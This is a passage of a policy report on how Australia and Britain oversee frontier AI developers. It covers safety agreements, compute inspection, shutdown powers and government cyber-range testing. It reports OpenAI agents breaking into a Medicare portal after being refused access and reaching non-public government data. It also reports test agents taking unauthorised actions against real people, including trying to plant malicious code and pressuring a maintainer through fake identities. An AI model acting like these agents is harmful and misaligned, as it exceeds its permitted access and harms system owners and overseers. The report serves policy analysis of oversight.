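Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, told AAP that making Anthropic's models safe would not be enough if those of Google, OpenAI and others were not. Even a binding contract with Anthropic would not have solved this problem. The department was open to similar arrangements with other companies, but each would have to agree separately, and the least cooperative developer would be the least likely to sign.

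### Why Anthropic cooperated

Officials' brief for Ayres partly supports Egan's view that developers engage with Australia because they hope to build there. Under "what we want", the officials listed Anthropic's investment first. Under "what they want", they wrote that Amodei wished to discuss his views on AI and opportunities to invest in Australia. The suggested talking points began with Australia's attractions for investors, including its stability, renewable energy, land and talent. The readable aims don't include early access to models, but the department blacked out another item on the list of what Anthropic wanted and much of the rest of the brief.

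Anthropic gave a different explanation, saying that its cooperation with the Australian institute "mirrors" its arrangements with safety institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. According to the ministerial brief, the United States was the only country where Anthropic was building its own data centres. If so, Britain and Japan had obtained similar cooperation without hosting one, and Australia probably did not need to offer to host one either. Egan could reply that Anthropic may hope to build in those countries as well. Even so, three safety institutes had these terms before Australia did, so Australia probably got them because it had an institute too.

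Australia was also a good market for Anthropic. When the company announced its Sydney office in March, it ranked the country fourth in the world for use of Claude relative to population. It said Australian businesses and government agencies, particularly those with rules about where their data could be stored, often asked for local computing capacity. A company with these customers has reasons to stay on good terms with the government even if it trains its models in Canada.

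Anthropic therefore probably made its promises about data centres because it was interested in Australia's land and power, but it would probably have agreed to cooperate on safety anyway. It would have had little reason to align itself with data-centre rules or forecast infrastructure needs if it had no interest in building. It had already agreed elsewhere to safety cooperation like that in clause 2.1. Egan's prediction that the companies would lose interest once they chose another country is still untested, because they had not given up on Australia.

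### An intrusion that OpenAI found first

The Anthropic memorandum did not bind OpenAI, and an identical one with OpenAI would not have required it to report an incident. In December 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with NEXTDC, an Australian data-centre company, for a large AI campus in western Sydney. The companies had yet to build the campus, and despite its interest in the project, OpenAI did not promptly tell the government about the breach that followed.

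In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test, without the usual safeguards of a public model. After failing to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a portal where researchers look up Medicare statistics. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It then read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

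OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The information it reached included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor but said the agent had "scale[d] the fence" after the portal refused it access.

The breach happened on 18 June US time, early on 19 June in Australia. The government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, and Information Age used them to reconstruct what happened next.

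| Australian date | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline | 88 |
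| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public | 97 |

OpenAI discovered the intrusion only because it was searching its old test and training runs for misbehaviour. It had started that search after its agents attacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI then took another four weeks to tell Australia, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts". It sent the news to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the delay and the choice of inbox.

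Australia's personal contacts with developers did not fill the gap. On 7 August, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said in Walker's (2026) interview, *Australia's Plan to Turn Compute Into Sovereign AI*, that the government had "good contacts" inside the frontier companies and learned from them how the companies used their own models. In early September, Marles met Altman. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news report reposted by HeadTopics, says that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach some three weeks before the meeting, but that the government received no formal notice until about a week after it. Altman may not have known about the breach when they met. But if a meeting between a deputy prime minister and a chief executive does not reveal an incident like this, closer relations with individual researchers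 might not either.

The government was slow as well. Its AI Safety Institute heard nothing for nine days after the email. On 19 September a staffer for the responsible minister asked the head of security at Services Australia whether the agency had involved the institute. He replied that it had not, because his team had focused on confirming and fixing the flaw. The staffer suggested informing the institute early the next week, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Any reporting duty, whether in a contract or a statute, would work only if somebody in Canberra recognised a serious report and passed it on.

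### The October hearing and what OpenAI changed

On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney. OpenAI had already confirmed that its agents had recently accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. Kwon said the company should have told those affected much sooner and had learned to give notice even when its information was incomplete, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

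That admission shows how dependent the Australian government was on the company. It learned of the intrusion from the company responsible, even though the portal was the government's own and ran on its own system.

OpenAI did make changes. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that it had added monitoring so that staff could stop training if a model used the internet in a way it was not supposed to. It was also spending more than US$500,000 a day and using about 7,000 dedicated chips to search for past incidents. Kwon said the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to making models behave as intended had risen to a "low double-digit percentage".

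Australia can claim little credit for this. OpenAI began the search before anyone in Canberra knew of the breach, and it eventually notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. The attack on Hugging Face is a more plausible cause than Australian pressure. The change most closely connected with Australia's complaints is Kwon's promise to a committee to give notice earlier and through better channels, but the government could not enforce that promise.

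Anthropic told the same hearing that it had looked for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, said it would report any misbehaviour by its agents "within a matter of days, or sooner". This commitment was more specific than anything in the April memorandum. Both companies said they would welcome a legal duty to report. Their support makes such a duty easier to legislate, although it probably also means they expect compliance to be little of a burden.

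### Whether a training site would have helped

If Australia had already signed Egan's contract with OpenAI, including a duty to report incidents involving internal models, OpenAI would have had to report the breach to Australia once it found it in August. That could have cut most of the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, when OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, unless the contract also required OpenAI to monitor its agents continuously or let outsiders do so.

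Australia could also impose a reporting duty without hosting a data centre. The harm occurred on an Australian government server, and parliament could require any developer that sells AI in Australia to report such an intrusion, wherever its chips are. A rule tied to hosting might cover less. The Australian Academy of Science has asked for mandatory incident reporting where developers train or test high-risk agents in Australia or on Australian infrastructure. That rule would have applied to the Medicare breach only if OpenAI had been running the agent on machines in Australia.

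Local training could still make a duty easier to enforce, because the developer would have equipment in the country to protect. Abigail Bradshaw of the Australian Signals Directorate also suggested to the committee that the government could require companies training in Australia to let it test their newest models early and propose safety improvements. Before a developer gives a model internet access, such tests could reveal a tendency to break into websites. But they would have to include the internal versions that developers use for research, since OpenAI's agent was not on sale.

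### From voluntary expectations to proposed law

Before the breach came to light, Australia had decided to replace its voluntary approach to data centres. In July 2026 Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI (*AI in Australia's interests*), which they expected parliament to pass early in 2027. Large data centres would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of their grid connections, cut their consumption when the grid needed it and use water efficiently. An Office of AI in the prime minister's department would coordinate the work. Austrade's *Australia to develop world-first framework for AI investment* adds that the standards would absorb the March Expectations, so the Expectations, which Anthropic had voluntarily promised to follow, would in time become legally binding on everyone.

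The July announcement mentioned safety, but its detailed duties concerned energy, water and copyright. Detailed duties for model developers came after the breach. On 12 October the parliamentary committee sent Albanese early advice that distinguished between companies that sell AI in Australia and companies that train it there. Under the terms reported in UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which relays a report by the broadcaster ABC, developers deploying models or agents in Australia would have to track incidents and report them by set deadlines. Those training frontier models in the country would also have to give the Australian Signals Directorate early access to new models.

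The committee's advice was the closest an official Australian body had come to the bargain Egan describes. It treated incident reporting as a condition of doing business in Australia, but asked for early access to models only from companies that wanted to train there. If parliament follows this advice, the additional safety benefit of hosting will be whatever the Signals Directorate learns by testing models early.

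On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned into the breach. It promised an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays the Guardian, lists six duties under consideration for developers:

- keep safety controls in place throughout development and deployment;
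- identify and manage serious risks;
- notify the government of incidents promptly;
- allow independent assessments of their models;
- publish their safety frameworks;
- respond to changes in the standards.

The acceptance created no immediate obligations. The review's third recommendation was only to "consider" time-bound reporting, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that it contained no reporting rule or start date. The government also did not publish the review's findings, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a blog that follows AI incidents. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the recommendations addressed what had gone wrong.

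OpenAI was unlikely to face any penalty. The Australian Federal Police told the committee that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics described the agent's actions as lawful, but no court had considered the question, and Marles had said in September that it was open. Under existing law, a developer might argue that it never intended its agent to break in. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to plead that they "did not know the computer was loaded". The review asked officials to consider a new offence of failing to prevent harm, which would let prosecutors charge a developer that had not taken reasonable precautions.

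The committee's final report, with 46 recommendations, appeared shortly before 2 December. It proposed placing independent evaluators inside developers with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities, according to *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman. Evaluators with that access might have noticed the Medicare breach before OpenAI's own search found it in August. The committee also wanted to stop regulators from penalising a company on the basis of its mandatory disclosures about unauthorised activity, while leaving them free to investigate independently. This would reduce the incentive to conceal incidents that developers have under contractual fines alone.

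The committee suggested that companies training their models abroad could meet the same requirements through the international network of safety institutes. Evaluators in London or Washington could then assess the models and share the results with the Australian government. If that arrangement worked, Australia could get much of what Egan wants from a training site without hosting one. It would depend on foreign institutes being willing to share their findings and on developers allowing them to.

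### The institute, copyright and the missing training site

The Australian AI Safety Institute would have to do much of this work. Ministers announced it on 25 November 2025, and it began work in early 2026. Information Age reported that Helen Wilson, a deputy secretary in the industry department, told the committee the institute had already recruited Australians from Silicon Valley. So some expatriates had come home before any frontier developer trained models in Australia, although Wilson thought local training would attract more. The institute also helped review the breach. The committee wanted the government to give the institute more money. Without it, Australian staff might do little more in the joint evaluations Anthropic promised in April than watch tests that larger institutes had designed.

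Copyright remained the main obstacle to a training site. In October 2025, the government ruled out a text and data mining exception, which would let developers copy works to train models without permission. Its position was the same in July 2026, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*. That month, Albanese said that anything less than artists' control over their work was "theft", according to Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year*. By September, however, documents tabled in parliament showed that the government was considering a narrower route, which would let developers train on Australian material if they reached financial deals with a substantial number of rights holders.

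Jenna Priestley, an official in the Attorney-General's Department, told the committee that the aim was partly to attract investment that would give the government "more leverage" over how developers compensate creators. Copyright officials and security officials hoped to use the same data centres to win different concessions. A developer that agreed to pay creators generously might resist strict terms on early access, and the government would then have to decide which mattered more.

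The companies held their position. OpenAI's Ann O'Leary said it could not set up a training centre under existing law, and Jeff Bleich of Anthropic called individual licences technically impossible, according to HeadTopics' *Defence Report Accuses Big Tech of Using National Security*. If O'Leary is right, the planned NEXTDC campus could be used to run OpenAI's models for users, but not to train frontier models until the law changed.

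The same article describes a report by Michael Shoebridge, a former senior intelligence official, who argues that changing copyright law for national security would be a bad bargain. He says Australian agencies can already buy access to advanced models, and that training an American company's model in a local data centre would not give Australia ownership or control of it. The recording industry commissioned the report and has an obvious interest in its conclusion, but the Signals Directorate does already have access to the most advanced models, which supports his claim about access. Bradshaw worried that this access depended entirely on a digital connection to the United States. A training site would not remove that dependence unless the company also agreed to run the finished model in Australia and keep it available there.

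By 4 December 2026 the government had not made the copyright change that both companies wanted, so neither had a clear reason to sign a training contract of the kind Egan proposes. Information Age's *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns* reported in late November that the government planned to legislate Australia's safety duties and set up the regulator in 2027. Until then, if another agent broke into an Australian government website, the developer would have only a voluntary commitment to report it.

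## Inspection, reporting and shutdown: powers a host could use over a data centre

A memorandum or a contract gives a host government only what the developer agrees to. But its parliament can impose duties on the operators of data centres in the country without the developer's consent, much as it does on banks and chemical plants. It could require operators to admit inspectors, report large training runs and switch machines off when a minister or a court orders it. A government can normally send inspectors only to sites on its own territory, so any safety gained this way would be a benefit of hosting.

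### Why governments can regulate compute

Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating compute on the basis of four of its properties. They also rate the other things a developer needs, and the finished model, on each property.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable (the holder can keep others from using it) | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
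| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply chain | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The largest data centres can be detected because they cover several football fields, cost up to several billion dollars, and need permits and a great deal of power. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023. An operator could still hide one underground or inside another industrial site.

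Compute is excludable because two users cannot use the same computing power at once, and whoever holds a chip controls its network connection and power supply. Algorithms are harder to withhold, and the American government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips, and each type has a known speed and memory. The supply chain is concentrated because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and depends on ASML's machines.

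A trained model is hard to detect because a single copy runs on relatively few chips. Once a developer has sent a copy abroad, the host has little chance of finding out who is running it. A host's powers over a site are therefore most useful during training, before there is a finished model to copy.

### What operators could do for a regulator

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators give much of the work of oversight to compute providers, the companies that run data centres and rent out the chips. It compares these companies with banks, which governments require to check customers' identities, keep records and stop illegal payments. Compute providers would protect models from theft, record how much compute each customer used, check what large customers were doing, and cut off those who broke the rules. Janet Egan, one of the paper's co-authors,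 later made the case for training in Australia.

Suppose a developer wants to rent 60,000 chips. The operator confirms the developer's identity and ultimate owner, and the developer declares what it will use the chips for. While the job runs, the operator compares the declaration with its own measurements and follows up if they don't match. It reports the run if the law requires it, and keeps records so that investigators can trace an incident to a customer. If the developer lacks a required approval, the operator refuses to start the job or stops it. Very few customers need this much compute, so the rules would not affect most of an operator's business.

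Operators already collect most of the necessary data for billing and maintenance, and they can already cut off a customer's account. Heim and colleagues found that operators generally cannot block a single model, because they would have to look at the customer's code or data to recognise it. If a regulator ordered an operator to stop a dangerous model, the operator would probably have to stop everything that customer was running.

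This arrangement works badly when the operator and the developer have the same interests. Google trains models in its own data centres, and Amazon has close financial ties with Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that such companies have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps operating licences. A host could grant and withdraw those licences, but it would also need inspectors who could tell when an operator's records were wrong.

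The proposal was also written with the United States in mind. The Department of Commerce's 2024 *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would require American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report large training runs. Heim and colleagues suggest that, to avoid conflicts with allies, operators could report to the government of the customer's country, which would share some of the information with Washington. If an American developer trained a model in Australia, the report would go to the American government, and Australia would need its own law to receive it.

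### What an inspector could see

An operator's records say a good deal about how much computing a customer does and very little about why.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records of chips and hours | The most computing the customer could have done | How hard the chips worked |
| Power use, and traffic between machines | Whether many machines are working on one large job | Which model they are training or running |
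| Measurements of chip use | A close estimate of the operations performed | What the operations were for |
| Traffic in and out of the site | Whether machines elsewhere may be taking part | What the messages contain |
| Code, data and settings | What the model learned from and how the developer tested it | Operators normally cannot look at these |

On-site inspectors could check the operator's figures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests counting the chips by their unique identifiers, then comparing the power they should draw with the power the site actually draws. If the site draws more, the operator might have undeclared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds security cameras and a practice from nuclear inspection, visiting during construction to check for hidden rooms or piping. The host is well placed to arrange such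 visits because the developer already needs its permission to build.

Telling training from inference is harder. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular communication between them and little internet traffic. In one study they cite, software identified which of ten kinds of AI model a job involved with 95% accuracy. But researchers in this field mostly generated the test jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than in a commercial data centre. A 5% error rate might also be too high if each error meant a false report to a regulator. The patterns also change. By 2026 OpenAI was monitoring how its models used the internet during training, so a lack of outside traffic had become a less reliable sign of training.

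These records would miss a lot, including attacks like the OpenAI agent's break-in to the Medicare portal. If OpenAI had been running that agent in Sydney, the data centre's operator would have seen a customer's chips running a model and some ordinary-looking web traffic. It would have had to read the traffic to know that the agent was attacking a government server. The operator's records might have helped investigators afterwards, but they probably would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed.

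Confidential computing might reveal more. Some AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, have a protected area that can verify certain facts about a job without exposing the code or data. A developer could use it to prove that it ran a particular safety test, or that it kept a particular dataset out of training. In 2024, Heim and colleagues said that nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use. Even if they work, proof that a developer ran a test doesn't show that the test was a good one.

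### Estimating the size of a training run

An inspector can estimate the number of operations in a training run from four figures:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that the job actually achieves. Heim and colleagues give an example of about 60,000 H100 chips running for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, at 34% utilisation. They calculate that this would reach 10²⁶ operations, which implies a top speed of about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip:

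60,000 × (6.3 × 10¹⁴) × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁶

That total was the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The result depends heavily on utilisation. An inspector with only the billing records would know how many chips were used and for how many days, and could calculate a ceiling of 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations by assuming that the chips ran at full speed throughout. At 30% utilisation the total would be 0.9 × 10²⁶, and the developer would not have to report. A host that wanted to enforce such a threshold would therefore need measurements from the chips, or at least power readings, although power use does not rise in proportion to the work done. It would also have to establish that the developer had trained one large model rather than several smaller ones that added up to the same total.

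The threshold is also out of date. In the example, reaching 10²⁶ operations takes 5.4 million chip-days. Epoch AI's figures for January 2026 put total capacity at 15 million H100 equivalents drawing over 10 gigawatts, which implies up to 1.5 million per gigawatt. At the same utilisation, a one-gigawatt site could pass 10²⁶ operations in about four days, and the three-gigawatt site that Egan discussed could do so in just over one. A threshold meant for exceptional runs would now cover routine work at such a site, and a host would have to keep raising it.

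Even a perfect count of operations would be a poor measure of safety. Two developers might each use 10²⁶ operations, one on a model that writes software and the other on a model trained on the genetic sequences of viruses. The count does not show whether either developer tested its model or what the tests found. Better algorithms also let developers get more from each operation, so a later model could be more dangerous than an earlier one and still fall below the threshold.

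The estimate is more useful for checking what developers say. If a developer declares three large runs and the operator's records suggest four, the regulator knows to ask about the discrepancy. Heim and colleagues compare this with a tax audit. But the regulator also needs a law that makes the developer answer. Neither that law nor a duty to report incidents has to depend on hosting.

### Checking an international agreement

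Host states might matter more if governments agreed to limit the pace of AI development. Egan told The Joe Walker Podcast that engineers and researchers from the major American AI companies had signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government for the means to "pace the frontier". The same month she attended a Vatican meeting that issued a declaration on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The declaration urged countries and companies not to move into it until they could monitor it and stop it if necessary. But developers are racing one another, and so are the United States and China. Neither country would want to slow down without a way to check that the other was slowing down too.

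Compute is again the easiest thing to check, but a treaty between only the United States and China would not cover the about 18% of recent AI compute that went to other countries. A developer could move a banned training run to a country that had not signed. To prevent this, every country with large AI data centres would need to join, or the signatories would need another way to monitor data centres in the countries that did not.

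*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, shows what joining could involve. Countries would accept continuous on-site checks of how their declared clusters use their chips. If the treaty's technical body could not get enough assurance that the chips were not doing banned work, such as large-scale training, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. The draft points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which increasingly uses round-the-clock surveillance alongside inspections. Under these terms, a host could lose the use of a data centre that was only answering customers' questions if the checks were too weak to confirm this.

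Egan compared verification for AI with verification of nuclear test bans. The 1963 test-ban treaty covered explosions in the air and under water but left out those underground, which seismologists could not yet reliably tell from earthquakes. Governments negotiated a comprehensive ban in the 1990s, after seismologists had learned to tell them apart. If the same pattern holds, an early AI agreement could limit training compute, which inspectors can estimate, but could not easily ban a dangerous ability that a model might acquire. Egan said that about 50 people in the world were working on verification for AI.

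Walker doubted that this was a reason to build in Australia, and Egan agreed that it was a separate question. When Walker pointed out that an American ally would not be a neutral host, Egan said she would "de-link" verification from who hosts the compute, since the United States and China both host it already. She wants many other countries to develop verification tools that work even between governments that distrust each other, and would like Australia's AI Safety Institute to contribute regardless of what the country decides about compute.

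Her answer weakens the case for attracting data centres to gain influence over a treaty. A country without any could still help design the methods. A country with several gigawatts of data centres could offer more, because the treaty would be incomplete without its consent, but it would be bargaining with other governments rather than with the developers.

### How developers could avoid the rules

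A developer that dislikes inspections can train somewhere else. Heim and colleagues expect some governments to offer light regulation to attract developers, as Ireland attracted multinationals with low corporate taxes. A duty to report large training runs, like the reporting terms in Egan's contract, would probably be too small a burden to drive developers away. A demand to examine code would be much more likely to do so.

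Heim and colleagues discuss a "club" of countries that would make access to advanced chips conditional on adopting the oversight rules. This would stop hosts from undercutting each other. But the United States and its allies control the supply of chips, so they would largely set the rules.

A developer could also avoid a threshold by splitting the work. It could do the first 45 days of the example run with one operator, then copy the half-trained model to a second operator in another country and finish there. Each operator would record about 0.5 × 10²⁶ operations, half the threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that operators measure the rate of computing as well as the total. Both operators would then see a customer using 60,000 chips at once, which is unusual enough to investigate. But the two countries would have to share their records to add up the two halves.

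Developers also have a legitimate reason to keep inspectors out. A frontier model is worth a lot of money and has military uses, so a government given access for safety purposes would be tempted to spy. Heim and colleagues cite a 2017 Chinese law that obliges companies to help the intelligence services, and 2022 orders that gave the US government access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Inspectors limited to chip counts, power and usage records would meet less resistance, but they would learn nothing about how the models behaved.

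### What the law requires of data centres

Governments already make data centres report some things. In the EU, owners and operators of sites with more than 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report on their energy performance by 15 May each year, according to Travers Smith's *Too Big to Ignore*. The reports include the amount of data going in and out, but not who is training what. The EU obtained this information by passing a law, without bargaining with each company. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes in *How should data centre operators manage artificial intelligence compliance risk* (2025) that the EU's AI Act also puts some obligations on data-centre operators. But the EU's main powers to demand information about models apply to the companies that supply them, wherever the training takes place.

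Australia's planned duties for large AI data centres cover energy and water, and Malaysia does not require operators to disclose their end users. In Britain, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centres under its main cyber-security regulations for the first time. A minister told a committee of MPs in February 2026 that the bill would also update incident-reporting rules and give regulators powers to gather information and enforce the law, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026).

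According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, the bill covers most data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. The threshold is 10 megawatts for those that a company runs only for itself. The bill also applies to foreign operators that provide data centre services in Britain. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise operators, who would have to protect their sites and report serious incidents, according to Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres*.

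These duties are about keeping data centres secure and running. If a model at a British site attacked someone else's computers, the site might keep working normally and the operator might have nothing to report. Neither the British duties nor the EU's energy rule requires an operator to tell the government about a customer's training run. A host that wanted such reports could use the same legal framework, but it would first have to create a duty to report training runs.

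### The British proposal for a shutdown power

Some British MPs wanted the bill to go further. Sobel (2026), in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and practise for emergencies. Breaking these rules would be a crime. The minister would have to explain a shutdown to Parliament within seven days. If officials shut down an operator's premises or systems, the operator could ask the High Court for relief, including compensation.

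The conditions for using the power are narrow. The minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system has contributed to a breach or failure of important computer systems, and that this poses a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale harm to human life. The system must also be available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. Andrea Miotti, the head of Control AI, which campaigned for the amendment, said the amendment would help if somebody were developing superintelligent AI on British soil, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. On a plain reading, the power would usually not cover a model still in training, because the developer would not yet have made the model available to anyone. It would usually not cover an internal research agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal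 either.

Eleven MPs supported the amendment, but the government did not. When Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords, the government replied that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", Mondaq reports. Closing a large data centre could interrupt banks and other services unrelated to the emergency, and the government might have to pay compensation. It could also frighten investors, who have committed £45 billion to British data centres since July 2024. A minister might accept these consequences to stop a catastrophe, but nobody would expect a shutdown over a late incident report, so the power would give Britain little influence over how developers behave from day to day.

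Heim and colleagues describe milder penalties that would be easier to use. An operator could pause one job, reduce the number of chips a customer can use or impose a fine. Losing half its chips for a week could be enough to make a developer in a race comply, and the operator's other customers would not notice.

A shutdown also stops only the copies running in Britain. If a model running in Texas attacked a British hospital, closing a data centre in Wales would not help. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) makes the related objection that British firms would still rely too much on foreign technology.

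In October 2026 the government proposed its own amendment to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment would help officials find out how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical article, says a new government clause tabled that month would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. Britain would not need to host a company's chips to use that power.

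## The United Kingdom: how its AI Security Institute gained testing access

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), was testing unreleased American models well before ministers tabled their October 2026 clause on inspecting AI companies. Developers give the institute access voluntarily. If it gained that access through skill and trust, other countries might be able to do the same without bargaining over data centres.

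### Promises that came before the institute

In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. Tech Monitor's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* reports that the government already had a £100 million taskforce on AI and was planning an international summit for later that year. The government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute.

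The developers made their first promise before the institute existed, so its skill at testing cannot explain that promise. They made it to a prime minister who had money to spend and a summit to host. They were also calling for some regulation at the time, according to Tech Monitor, and voluntary testing was probably an easy way to show that they were serious. Britain had the advantage of asking before other governments had set up their own testing bodies.

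The institute's skill probably did more to maintain its access. Its budget is nearly 18 times that of its Australian counterpart, on Merchant's figures. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with recruiting leading technical staff into government despite paying less than the private sector. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use its testing software, Inspect. A developer that submits a model therefore gets a demanding test from people who are not competitors, and can tell customers that government experts have examined the model.

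The agreements behind this access are voluntary. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign with both the British and American institutes, and Google DeepMind has a research memorandum with the AI Security Institute. Anthropic has its own arrangement, which it cited as a model for its cooperation with Australia. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, so access lasts only as long as the company allows it.

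### What the institute can test

The institute's tests of hacking ability show how much developers let it do. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, and has an AI agent try to break into them. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. The institute estimates a human expert would need 20 hours.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to complete the cyber range The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the range had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result shows that Mythos Preview could attack a small, weakly defended network once given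 access, but not whether it could defeat a well-defended one.

The institute had to keep building harder ranges. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems. The institute then spent five months on Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy, but two did.

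| Range | Results published | Model | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
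| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Zero Energy results need some caution. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. The count for GPT-6 Astra also leaves out one attempt that an unrelated fault cut short. Even so, the government had used its own tests, rather than the developers' claims, to measure a large rise in ability within eight months.

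That knowledge can reduce harm even if developers change nothing. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that after the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to fix weaknesses within hours rather than days and to take offline any systems they could not monitor. A government with early access can warn likely victims of an attack while it is still trying to persuade the developer to act.

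### The July runs and the test of GPT-6 Astra

Developers also let the institute switch off their cyber classifiers, the filters that stop a model from helping with hacking. This allows it to measure what a model can do without its usual protections, but also means that a mistake by the testers can affect people outside the test.

In July 2026 the institute compared a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had switched off the classifiers and given the agents live internet access so they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The institute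 found no evidence of resulting harm.

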